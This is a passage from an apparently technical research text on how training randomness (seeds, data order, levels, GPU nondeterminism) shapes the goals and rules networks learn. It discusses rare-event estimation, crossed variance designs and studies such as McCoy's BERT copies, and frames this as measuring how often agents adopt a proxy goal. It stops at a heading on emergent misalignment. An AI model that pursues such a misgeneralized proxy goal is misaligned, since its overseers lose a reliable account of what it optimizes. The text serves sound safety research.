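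In *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) studied a version of multilevel splitting that chooses the levels as it runs. It repeatedly removes the runs with the lowest maximum score and replaces them with branches of better ones. They proved that the estimated probability is correct on average for any choice of score and any number of runs, as long as the algorithm handles ties properly. A single estimate can still be far off if the score is bad. If most repetitions miss the route to the rare outcome, they give values that are too low, and an occasional very high value brings the average up to the correct probability. The paper reports cases in which confidence intervals based on two different scores did not overlap.

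An example from climate research shows how much the estimates can depend on the score. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, estimated how often extreme week-long heat waves occur in a climate model simple enough that they could check the results against 50,000 ordinary simulations. With only 400 simulations, branched according to a machine-learning weather forecast, they got accurate estimates for events as rare as once in 50,000 years. For events that occur once in 10,000 years, the method generally reduced the computation needed by a factor of more than 100, although by one measure the factor was only 10 for France. With the current temperature as the score, the estimates levelled off beyond about 100 years and falsely implied that heat waves have a maximum intensity. Tail extrapolation from 400 ordinary simulations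 gave ranges that included the right answer but were up to four times as wide.

The obvious score for a learned goal is the agent's current preference for the proxy, but this may be a poor predictor of the goal the agent ends up with. Splitting only works if that preference rises gradually or there is some other early sign. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that language models acquire some skills abruptly, at a random point in training. If a goal appeared that way, there would be no intermediate levels at which to branch.

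The copies must also be able to diverge. *GANISP* (2021) notes that branches of a random process diverge on their own, but cites a simulation of fluid flow in which small random disturbances failed to produce varied rare events. Training is random enough to separate the copies if the researcher gives each one a new seed. But all copies of a run share its initial weights, so if those weights largely determine the goal, only more starting runs will help.

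*Training neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling* (Mair, Rose and Garrahan, 2022) applied methods for rare trajectories to neural network training. It used them to find sets of networks that perform well together, which doesn't require knowing how often ordinary training would produce each network. Before relying on splitting for a goal that arises once in 10,000 runs, researchers could test it in the simplified maze on a goal that arises in about 5% of runs, where a few hundred ordinary runs would be enough to check the estimate.

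## Separating initial weights, data order and environment sampling

A designer who wants to change the goal an agent learns needs to know whether that goal depends mostly on the initial weights or on the levels sampled during training. To find out, a researcher has to vary these sources of randomness separately. The 100 maze agents trained on a yellow line don't show which matters more, because each new seed changed both the initial weights and the levels.

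### One generator for each source

Many training programs draw every random number from one generator with a single master seed. The first numbers set the initial weights, the next choose a level, and so on, so a new seed changes all of these at once. Changing the network can also change the levels by accident, because a wider layer uses more random numbers at the start, which leaves different numbers for every later choice.

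Each source of randomness can have its own generator and seed. Nagarajan and colleagues did this for agents that learned the Atari game Breakout with DQN. They seeded the initial weights separately and used other generators for the exploratory actions, the minibatches (the small batches of recorded steps used for each update) and the random number of idle moves at the start of each episode. With all seeds fixed and deterministic GPU calculations, repeated runs gave identical results, which they confirmed by comparing the networks' weights at intervals during training.

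A seed can control more than its name suggests, so its effects are worth checking. van der Wal and colleagues trained language models with a program that shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new data seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order. Their 45 new runs changed this seed and the initialization seed together, so the differences between runs can't be attributed to either seed alone.

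### Crossing the seeds

In a crossed design, every set of initial weights meets every data order and every list of levels. Five of each make 125 combinations. Let a, b and c number the weights, the order and the levels, and let r number repeated runs of the same combination. The agent's true preference score is then

θ_abcr = μ + W_a + D_b + E_c + (WD)_ab + (WE)_ac + (DE)_bc + (WDE)_abc + R_abcr.

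W_a is the effect of initial weights a, averaged over all orders and levels. D_b and E_c are the corresponding effects of the data order and the levels. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, (WE)_ac is large if certain weights lead to the proxy only with certain levels. R_abcr is what still differs between runs with the same three seeds. If the seeds are independent, the variances of these eight terms add up to the between-agent variance σ². Measured scores also contain random variation within each agent, which the researcher has to subtract or make negligible with long tests.

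An invented example with two factors shows the calculation. Each cell holds the preference scores of two runs with the same initial weights and the same list of levels:

| | Levels 1 | Levels 2 | Levels 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Weights 2 | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Weights 3 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.3 |
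| Mean | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Analysis of variance starts with four mean squares:

- Weights: the row means have a variance of 0.04. Multiplying by the six runs in each row gives 0.24.
- Levels: the column means have a variance of 0.01, which gives 0.06 in the same way.
- Interaction: after removing the row and column effects, six of the nine cell means are still 0.1 too high or too low. Their squares add up to 0.06. Dividing by (3 − 1)(3 − 1) = 4 and multiplying by the two runs per cell gives 0.03.
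- Repeats: the two scores in each cell have a variance of 0.005.

Each mean square except the last also contains variance from further down the list, which has to come off:

repeat runs = 0.005
interaction = (0.03 − 0.005)/2 = 0.0125
levels = (0.06 − 0.03)/6 = 0.005
weights = (0.24 − 0.03)/6 = 0.035

The total variance is 0.0575. The initial weights account for about 61% of it, the interaction between initial weights and levels for 22%, and the levels and repeat runs for 9% each. One run per cell would not be enough to separate the interaction from the repeat-run variance.

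Three sets of weights are far too few. If the row effects were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true variance of the row means would run from about 0.3 to 40 times the observed value. Extra runs within the same rows wouldn't help much, for the same reason that extra episodes don't replace extra agents.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Varying one source at a time while fixing the others at reference values takes fewer training runs, but in the table the result depends on the reference. With weights 3, the cell means are all equal, whereas with weights 1 they range from 0.6 to 0.9.

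Averaging over many references does not solve the problem. Varying only the weights produces a variance of 0.035 + 0.0125 + 0.005 = 0.0525, or 91% of the total. Varying only the levels produces 0.005 + 0.0125 + 0.005 = 0.0225, or 39%. The two shares add up to 130% because each includes all of the interaction and repeat-run variance.

In an extreme case, training amplifies small changes so strongly that any change effectively redraws the outcome at random, and W, D and E are all zero. Varying any one source while holding the others fixed then reproduces 100% of the variance. Neither the initial weights nor the levels would predict the goal on their own, but a researcher who varied only one of them might conclude that it decides the goal.

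Fixing one source and varying all the others gives a safer figure, and the reductions in variance from the different sources can't add up to more than 100%. In the example, fixing the weights cuts the variance by 61% on average and fixing the levels cuts it by 9%.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, came close to the extreme case with image classifiers. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 with only that source varying, and they trained another 100 with all sources varying. The third column below gives each group's variance (the squared standard deviation) as a share of the variance with all sources varying.

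| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Share of variance | Images on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 78% | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 92% | 10.6% |
| Random crops and flips of the images | 0.23 | 78% | 10.7% |
| GPU calculations | 0.22 | 72% | 10.5% |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 65% | 10.6% |
| All sources | 0.26 | 100% | 10.7% |

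The first four shares add up to about 320%. In one example for the fifth row, changing a single starting weight by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ altered the network's accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.3 points after two and 10.4 points after three. By the end of training, the two networks still differed, but their accuracy was almost the same again (90.0% and 90.1%).

These accuracies may say little about whether any source makes a network better overall. If two networks disagree on a share d of 10,000 images, and their errors on different images are unrelated, the standard deviation of accuracy is at most

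√(d/(2 × 10,000)),

which is 0.23 points for d = 10.7%. The observed values are about that size. They could therefore come almost entirely from disagreements about single images, as in Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks. A tiny change could likewise alter the levels in which an agent goes for the proxy, while its preference score still depended mostly on one source.

Not every training recipe amplifies small changes this much. When Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in a linear model, none of its predictions changed, but adding one hidden layer brought the effect back. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, networks that differed by one tiny change disagreed on 0.30% of images, compared with 0.56% when everything varied.

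Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* that variation between runs also depends on the architecture. They trained 40 networks per task and used a statistical model to divide each run into stages. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier went through the same stages in the same order. Removing batch normalization and residual connections, which stabilize training, introduced variation. Small transformers learning addition modulo 113 varied from the start, with some converging thousands of epochs before others, but stabilizing their training made them robust to the seed. Variance components estimated for one training recipe may therefore not hold after a change to the network.

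### Pretrained models: crossed and nested seeds

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on four language tasks. One seed set the initial weights of the new output layer, only 0.0006% of all the weights, and another set the order of the training examples. They ran every combination of the two seeds, with 25 of each on three tasks (625 runs per task) and 15 of each on the fourth, SST (225 runs).

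They reported the standard deviation of validation performance over all runs, and its average when one of the seeds stayed fixed. Comparing the squares gives a rough upper limit for each seed's own share of the variance. (It is an upper limit because squaring an average standard deviation underestimates the average variance.)

| Task | All runs | Initial weights fixed | Data order fixed | Initial weights, at most | Data order, at most |
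|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 10% | 6% |
| RTE | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 9% | 6% |
| CoLA | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 21% | 12% |
| SST | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | about 0% | 27% |

Dodge and colleagues concluded that weight initialization and data order contribute comparably. That is fair for the three smaller tasks, but both contributions are small. In every task, the separate effects of the two seeds together explain at most a third of the variance. Each combination of seeds was run only once, so the data can't separate the effect of their interaction from that of anything else that varied.

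Some seeds seem to be better than others. Dodge and colleagues compared the best seed with the worst for each source and task, and all eight p-values were below 0.05. But even if all 25 seeds were equally good, comparing the best with the worst would typically give a p-value of around 0.01, and five of the eight are no lower than that. The exceptions are the initial weights on MRPC (0.000002) and RTE (0.0003) and the data order on SST (0.00001). One initialization was also the best on two tasks, second best on another and third best on the last, which would be unlikely if initialization had no effect.

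The seeds in *The MultiBERTs*, by Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), are nested. They pretrained 25 copies of BERT from scratch, with different initial weights and data orders. On top of each copy they trained five classifiers with different seeds to work out whom a pronoun refers to. If P_a is the effect of pretraining seed a and F_ab the effect of classifier b on that copy, the mean over a copy's five classifiers has variance

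Var(P) + Var(F)/5.

Subtracting a fifth of the variance within copies isolates the effect of pretraining. But F includes both the classifier seed's own effect and its interaction with the pretrained copy, and only a crossed design would separate the two.

Accuracy was similar across pretraining seeds, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. But gender bias, measured as the correlation between the system's errors and the real share of women and men in each occupation, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Sellam and colleagues attribute some of this variation to the classifiers but a large part to the pretraining seed. A bias score isn't a goal, but the combination of similar accuracy and different behaviour is what matters for learned goals.

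The experiment also shows how shared seeds help compare two recipes. Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining all 25 copies on text with swapped gendered pronouns. The ranges of correlations before and after overlapped, but comparing each copy with its own earlier version showed an average drop from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). They also pretrained 25 new models on the altered text from scratch, which couldn't be paired with earlier versions. These models seemed significantly less biased than the continued ones when the analysis allowed only for chance in the seeds (p = 0.005), but allowing also for the limited sample of 60 occupations raised the p-value to 0.13. A comparison of learned goals could likewise overstate the significance of a difference if it treats the test levels as fixed rather than as a sample.

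In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects were the same and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of objects. They ran each configuration with five seeds, starting from the same pretrained weights each time. In their best configuration, a vision transformer trained on random squiggles, four runs generalized almost perfectly and one did much worse on all three unfamiliar sets. In another, a convolutional network trained on handwritten characters, two of the five runs did worse in the same way.

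Tartaglini and colleagues report that the runs differed only in how the training images were divided into batches. If so, data order alone can decide between two ways of generalizing. But each model also had a new linear classifier on top, and if the seed set its starting weights, the runs differed in more than their batches. Five runs are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. For an outcome seen in one of five runs, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 72%. Since the pretrained weights never varied, the experiment can't show whether data order matters more than they do.

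### Agents that produce their own data

Because a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, fixing the levels and the random numbers doesn't fix its experience. Suppose two maze agents with different initial weights play the same list of levels with the same exploration seed. At step 40, the same random number makes both move up, but one is near the yellow line and the other is in a corner. The minibatch generator later picks recorded step 5,000 in both runs, but the two recordings have different contents. The agent that solves mazes faster also gets further down the list, so the two agents don't even train on the same set of levels. W_a therefore includes every effect of the initial weights, including the effects of the differences in experience they cause. This is the right quantity for somebody who can choose the initial weights, but it doesn't show that the starting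 filters directly biased the agent toward a goal.

Several things can still stay fixed:

- the level played in episode 1, 2, 3 and so on, or a closed set of levels (which an agent may memorize if the set is small);
- the random numbers behind exploratory actions and chance events;
- the positions from which the algorithm draws recorded steps.

If all the random numbers come from one long sequence, an episode that ends one step early shifts every number after it. Calculating each number from the seed, the episode and the step avoids this.

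To separate the effect of initial weights from that of experience, a researcher could record everything one agent saw and did, then train agents with other initial weights on the recording. However, these agents could never make their own mistakes and see the results, so this is a different training method and might produce different goals.

Nagarajan and colleagues measured how much single sources matter in reinforcement learning. They trained five agents per source and tested each from 100 starting positions, without random actions:

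| What varied | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| GPU calculations | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Minibatches | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |

(A further group played a version of the game with random repeated actions. It scored only 29.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 10.9, so its figures aren't comparable.)

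The initial weights seem to matter most. Agents that differed only in these weights still shared much of their early experience, because all actions are random at first, but Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that this wasn't enough to overcome a permanent difference between the networks. Each standard deviation comes from only five runs, however, so its 95% interval extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The spread from initial weights differed from the spread from GPU calculations only at the 10% significance level, and it didn't differ significantly from the spread from exploration. When Nagarajan and colleagues scored each agent at its best moment in training, minibatches had the largest standard deviation (33.0, compared with 31.0 for initial weights), because of one exceptional agent. They trained no group in which all sources varied, so we can't calculate each source's share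 of the total variation from these figures.

### A floor set by the hardware

Computers round every result, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digit of the sum. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits a sum between many processors, and the order in which they finish can vary. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. In Breakout, such differences took tens of thousands of steps to become large enough to make agents choose different actions, but by the end the scores had a relative standard deviation of 12%.

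As long as GPU calculations are nondeterministic, training runs will vary even when every seed is fixed, so controlling seeds can't reduce the variance below that level. GPU nondeterminism has no seed of its own. Researchers can only turn it off, which slowed Summers and Dinneen's training by about 15%.

Turning off nondeterminism reduces R, the variance between repeat runs, to zero because every repeat yields the same agent. Training is still sensitive to tiny differences, however, so each combination of seeds gives one fixed outcome that may be just as arbitrary, and this variance is now counted as part of the interaction. The estimated interaction therefore need not reflect a meaningful joint effect of certain weights and certain levels. To check, the researcher can repeat each combination with one initial weight changed by the smallest possible amount. If these near-copies differ as much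 as would be expected from the interaction, it is probably just amplified noise.

In tests by Nagarajan and colleagues, even a deterministic program produced different learning curves on two machines. So if one set of initial weights runs on one machine and the next set on another, the effect of the weights can't be separated from the effect of the hardware. Assigning the runs to machines at random avoids this.

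### Branching from a checkpoint

A crossed design shows which source of randomness affects the learned goal, but not when in training the goal becomes fixed. To find out when, a researcher can make copies of a partly trained agent and vary only the randomness in the rest of their training.

The model for this is the instability analysis that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They then mixed the final weights W₁ and W₂ in all proportions and measured how far the error rose along the way:

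instability = the maximum over α of error(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − the mean of error(W₁) and error(W₂),

with α between 0 and 1. *Model Merging* (2026), a work on combining trained networks, calls this kind of rise a loss barrier. Frankle and colleagues counted a network as stable if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

Only the smallest network that Frankle and colleagues tested was stable from the start. For the others, mixing copies made at step 0 could raise the error to the level of random guessing. Two networks on CIFAR-10 became stable after 1.5% to 3% of the training steps, and two larger ones on ImageNet after 16% to 20%. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which might also explain this pattern. To rule this out for the CIFAR-10 networks, the researchers trained every copy for the full number of steps after the split, and the results didn't change.

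Summers and Dinneen ran a similar test but measured how much accuracy varied between copies. They kept training deterministic at first and switched the randomness on later. Even when they switched it on after 50 of 500 epochs, accuracy varied almost as much as with randomness from the start. The two results are compatible, since copies can end up in one connected region of weights and still disagree about many images.

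For goals, neither measure is quite right. Two mouse agents could have the same training error, with no barrier between them, while one seeks the cheese and the other the corner. Conversely, swapping two hidden neurons together with their connections can create a barrier between networks that behave identically. The natural measure is the preference score itself:

1. Train an agent for k steps and save its complete state, including its weights, the optimizer's running averages, any recorded experience and the unfinished episodes.
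2. Make two or more copies and give each one new seeds for everything that follows.
3. Train the copies to the end and measure their preference scores.
4. Repeat this with other agents and other values of k.

The share of the variance that is already settled at step k is

S(k) = 1 − (average variance among copies of the same agent)/σ².

With two copies per agent, half the average squared difference between their scores estimates the variance among copies. Suppose σ² = 0.09, and copies made at the start, after 1 million steps and after 3 million steps have variances of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.01. S(k) is then 11%, 44% and 89%, so most of the goal settles between the start and 3 million steps. S(0) is the share due to the initial weights alone, which the crossed design estimates from W_a.

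It's important to compare the copies at the end of training, because agreement at the checkpoint itself can be misleading. Networks may all follow the same simple rule early in training and diverge later. Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared multiple-choice answers from language models trained with different seeds. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000.

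### A small crossed experiment on goals

The experiments above measured accuracy, game scores or bias. An experiment on goals could start with the simplified maze, where a run takes 40 minutes. The recipe with a yellow line on textured backgrounds is a good candidate because its agents differed widely when they had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Either the starting filters or the early levels could explain the differences.

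Ten sets of initial weights, ten lists of levels and two runs per combination make 200 runs, or about five and a half days on one GPU. The two runs for each combination would have different seeds for actions and minibatches, so R would include variation from these seeds as well as from the hardware. Repeating 20 of the runs with every seed unchanged would show how much of R is due to hardware alone. Each agent would play 1,000 test levels, as in the original study, so chance variation within each agent's results would be negligible.

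If the initial weights accounted for 20% of the variance and the levels had no effect of their own, an ordinary F-test would detect the effect of the weights in roughly 80% to 95% of such experiments. The figure depends on how the remaining variance divides between interaction and repeat runs, and on the scores being close to normally distributed. If the weights accounted for 10%, the chance would be only about 60%. Five sets of each would require a quarter as much training but could detect only a dominant source of variance.

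If the weights had a large effect, it would be worth studying the starting filters more closely, for example by giving agents different filters but the same weights everywhere else. A large effect of the levels would suggest that the backgrounds were responsible. If most of the variance came from the interaction and the repeat runs, branching would be the better next step. Twenty of the finished agents could each serve as one copy, so the researcher would only need to train one new copy per agent from each of the checkpoints saved at 10%, 25% and 50% of training, which would take about 29 more GPU hours.

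## Populations of classifiers and language models

Some of the largest populations of retrained networks are classifiers and language models, which don't move through an environment and mostly don't have goals in the sense used so far. How much we can learn from them about agents depends on whether researchers measured skills or learned rules. A skill, such as adding long numbers, is something a network either learns or fails to learn in a training run. A learned rule is one of several ways of doing the same task that all fit the training data. Rules are more like goals than skills are, because two networks with different rules can both be competent, like a mouse that seeks the cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner.

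### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

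The copies then took a second test, HANS, which targets shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. It often works, but it fails when subject and object change places, since a doctor visiting a lawyer doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. HANS is therefore a distinguishing test for rules. The table gives the copies' accuracy on five kinds of sentence pair for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer:

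| What misleads the shortcut | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

McCoy and colleagues didn't subtract sampling noise, but it can't explain the spread in the first four rows. Even a test with only 100 swapped pairs would add noise with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The high scorers also weren't simply answering "doesn't imply" more often regardless of the sentences, since every copy scored at least 93% on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer.

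Copies that score almost the same on the ordinary test therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on the shortcut, and a researcher who had fine-tuned only one copy could have reported almost any figure from 0% to 66%. Most copies did not follow a single rule consistently, though. If each had always or never used the shortcut on swapped pairs, a mean of 19% would imply a standard deviation of 39 points, more than twice the observed 17. The copies varied little on the passives, where nearly all of them used the shortcut nearly every time. As with the maze agents, the same population can look uniform in one test and varied in another.

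McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many equally good solutions, and that small accidents determine which one it reaches. They propose stronger inductive biases or more varied training sentences as remedies. They also describe earlier experiments on artificial tasks. In one, McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 100 networks of each of six types on data that fitted two generalizations equally well. Some types chose the same generalization in every run, while other types strongly preferred one generalization in some runs and the opposite one in others. In another, Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks on a task that required combining known steps in new ways, and only a small number generalized well.

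### Stress tests on retrained models

The 100 copies shared one pretrained network, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with the larger version of BERT. They pretrained five networks that differed only in their seed and fine-tuned each 20 times on the same inference task. Ordinary accuracy again stayed within about one percentage point, while accuracy on HANS and on eleven other stress tests generally varied much more. A network's ordinary accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy on HANS (a rank correlation of 0.07).

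They report an F statistic for each test, which compares the variance between the five pretrained networks with the variance among fine-tunings of the same network. With 20 fine-tunings per network, it gives a rough estimate of the pretraining seed's share of the total variance:

share = (F − 1)/(F + 19).

For HANS, F is 4.95 and the share is about 16%. For the other language inference stress tests, the share ranges from about 16% to 55% and is highest for sentences containing spelling errors. Five pretrained networks are too few to estimate the share precisely. Even if the scores were normally distributed, the 95% interval for HANS would run from about 3% to 67%.

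D'Amour and colleagues also measured how strongly networks associate occupations with gender. They fine-tuned the same five networks to judge how similar two sentences are, then compared the ratings when a sentence about, for example, a doctor was paired with the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Across 100 fine-tuned networks, the correlation between the difference in ratings and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while performance on the task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. In a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. According to the formula, the pretraining seed accounts for about 30% of the variance in the first task and 26% in the second.

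Their image experiments measured a skill, recognizing objects in unfamiliar conditions. Fifty networks trained from scratch on ImageNet had a mean accuracy of 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They trained 30 more networks from a single checkpoint of a larger pretrained model. On the standard images these varied by 0.09 points, and on low-contrast versions by 1.9, compared with 0.8 for the networks trained from scratch. Sharing a starting point doesn't guarantee that runs will stay close together. (Those 30 runs used three ways of drawing the new layer's initial weights, so they pool three slightly different recipes.)

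D'Amour and colleagues used permutation tests to separate real differences from sampling noise. The differences were statistically significant on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings (p = 0.002 and below 0.001 for the two groups), but not on standard ImageNet (p = 0.20 and 0.47).

The same check showed that chance could explain some apparent differences in a medical test. Ten classifiers of skin conditions differed only in the initial weights of the layers added for fine-tuning, and their accuracy seemed to vary more for some skin types than for others. The variation was compatible with chance for skin type II (437 images, p = 0.29) and less so for skin type IV (798 images, p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues treat these results as exploratory.

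### Gradual odds and sudden jumps

Language models sometimes seem to acquire a skill suddenly once they reach a certain size. Zhao and colleagues investigated how much of this suddenness comes from looking at only one run per size. Their main task was addition, with the digits in reverse order and markers that help the network line them up. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers of 40 digits. They varied network size by changing either the number of layers or the width of each layer, and at each size they trained 200 networks, each from a different random seed. They tested every network on 64,000 sums, so sampling noise was negligible.

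At many network sizes, the scores were bimodal, with one group of runs near the bottom of the scale and another much higher. The researchers counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the sums exactly right. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped abruptly, whereas the mean score, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where the high-scoring group first appeared.

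Suppose failed runs score 0% and successful runs score 90%, and the share of successful runs rises from 40% at one network size to 60% at the next size up. The mean score then rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a breakthrough, and a 16% chance of seeing the reverse, which looks as if the larger network lost the skill.

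In a second task, networks learned to count from one number to another and then had to produce sequences twice as long as any in training. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 networks of each size, using different random seeds, and set the success threshold at 50%. As the networks got wider, mean accuracy fell and then rose again. But the successful runs improved steadily, and the dip came entirely from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded. The mean preference score of a population of agents could mislead in the same way. It could fall because fewer agents adopt the proxy, even as those that do adopt it pursue it more consistently.

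Both tasks measure skills, and a failed run lacks the skill. A third experiment tested which of two rules networks learned for turning statements into questions. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary. All the question examples in training fit both rules. For example, both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the same question. They give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", because the first auxiliary is not in the main clause. On such sentences, a network should score 100% if it follows the grammatical rule and 0% if it always moves the first auxiliary.

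The networks also learned to copy statements, and the researchers varied how many of those statements had a clause in the middle, which encourages the grammatical rule. When 10% had one, the 80 seeds split between runs that scored near 0% and runs that scored 80% to 100%. Even when all the copied statements had one, some runs still learned the wrong rule. When 90% had one, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, so most applied neither rule consistently, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. Dip tests confirmed that the split in the larger networks also appeared in a continuous measure of error.

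The question task is the closest of these experiments to the mouse and the corner. Two rules solve the training task, and the seed helps decide which one a run learns. The share of runs that learn the wrong rule corresponds to an adoption rate. The comparison between sizes also suggests that network capacity may affect whether a population is graded or bimodal, so a graded result for a small agent may not hold for a larger one.

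### Fifty pretraining runs

Van der Wal and colleagues compared 50 language models, the PolyPythias, which range from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the models trained for 143,000 steps on the same collection of text, with ten seeds per size. Runs of the same size mostly turned out alike. They ended with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, a simple classifier could read about the same amount of grammatical information from their internal representations, and they went through the phases of training at similar times. These results mainly concern skills, and they were stable even though two runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers.

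The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, whose accuracy dropped suddenly during training. To compare how the runs developed, van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states, based on measurements of the weights such as their size and variance. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers departed from this pattern long before their accuracy dropped. They entered the third state early, never reached the fourth in the normal way and later fell back to an earlier state.

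Predicting a run's final performance reliably required data from at least the first 120,000 steps, which limits its use as an early warning. The prediction is also probably weaker than it looks, because it fits only ten final scores, using the time each run spent in the five states, and two outliers account for most of the variation in those scores. The failure rate at this size is also uncertain, since two failures in ten runs give an exact 95% interval of 3% to 56%. Training went wrong in those two runs, so they are more like agents that fail a capability check than agents with an unusual goal.

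Gender bias varied more between the runs, as it did in the MultiBERTs. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from unreliable bias benchmarks rather than real differences in bias, but they didn't separate the two. They released about 7,000 checkpoints, so other researchers can check whether a finding about one run holds for the rest. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, for example, Rivière and Trott (2025) used all of the smallest model's seeds to repeat their analysis of how it learns to handle ambiguous words.

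### Lucky seeds and certified robustness

Some seeds of Jordan's image classifiers did well on one half of a test and no better than average on the other. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports a different result for another property, certified robustness. A classifier is certifiably robust on an image if software can prove that no small change to the pixels alters its answer. Le and Cao trained ten networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and ten on pictures of the surface of Mars with or without frost. They ran the proof software on 100 test images per network, for up to five minutes per image, and repeated this with several limits on how much a pixel may change.

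At one limit, the digit classifiers were certifiably robust on an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation between seeds of 28.9 percentage points. Their accuracy varied by only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%. Still, networks with nearly equal accuracy differed in how robust the software could prove them to be. For the Mars classifiers, the standard deviation in certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the limit.

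Le and Cao then split the 100 images in half and correlated the networks' scores on the two halves. For digits, the correlation was at least 0.97 at every limit, so a seed that did well on one half also did well on the other. For Mars, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. They conclude that a lucky seed's advantage carries over in some datasets but not in others.

There is a simpler explanation for at least part of that difference. Each half contains only 50 images, which adds a lot of noise, and noise lowers a correlation more when the real differences are small. If r is the correlation between two equivalent halves, the share of the variance in the full scores that reflects real differences is about

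2r/(1 + r).

For the digits, with r = 0.986 at the limit above, this share is 99%. In the worst case for Mars, r = 0.311 and the share is 47%, which reduces the observed standard deviation of 5.9 points to a real one of about 4. Some Mars seeds may therefore be reliably better than others, but by too little to detect with 50 images. With ten networks, the 95% interval for the Mars correlation is also wide, from about −0.4 to 0.8.

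Certified robustness depends partly on what the software can prove in five minutes, so it is neither a goal nor quite a skill. But it can vary between seeds even when the same networks' accuracy barely does. Le and Cao found 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness of up to 9.85 points without reporting a confidence interval. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) finds, in simulations of medical imaging comparisons, that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

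### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

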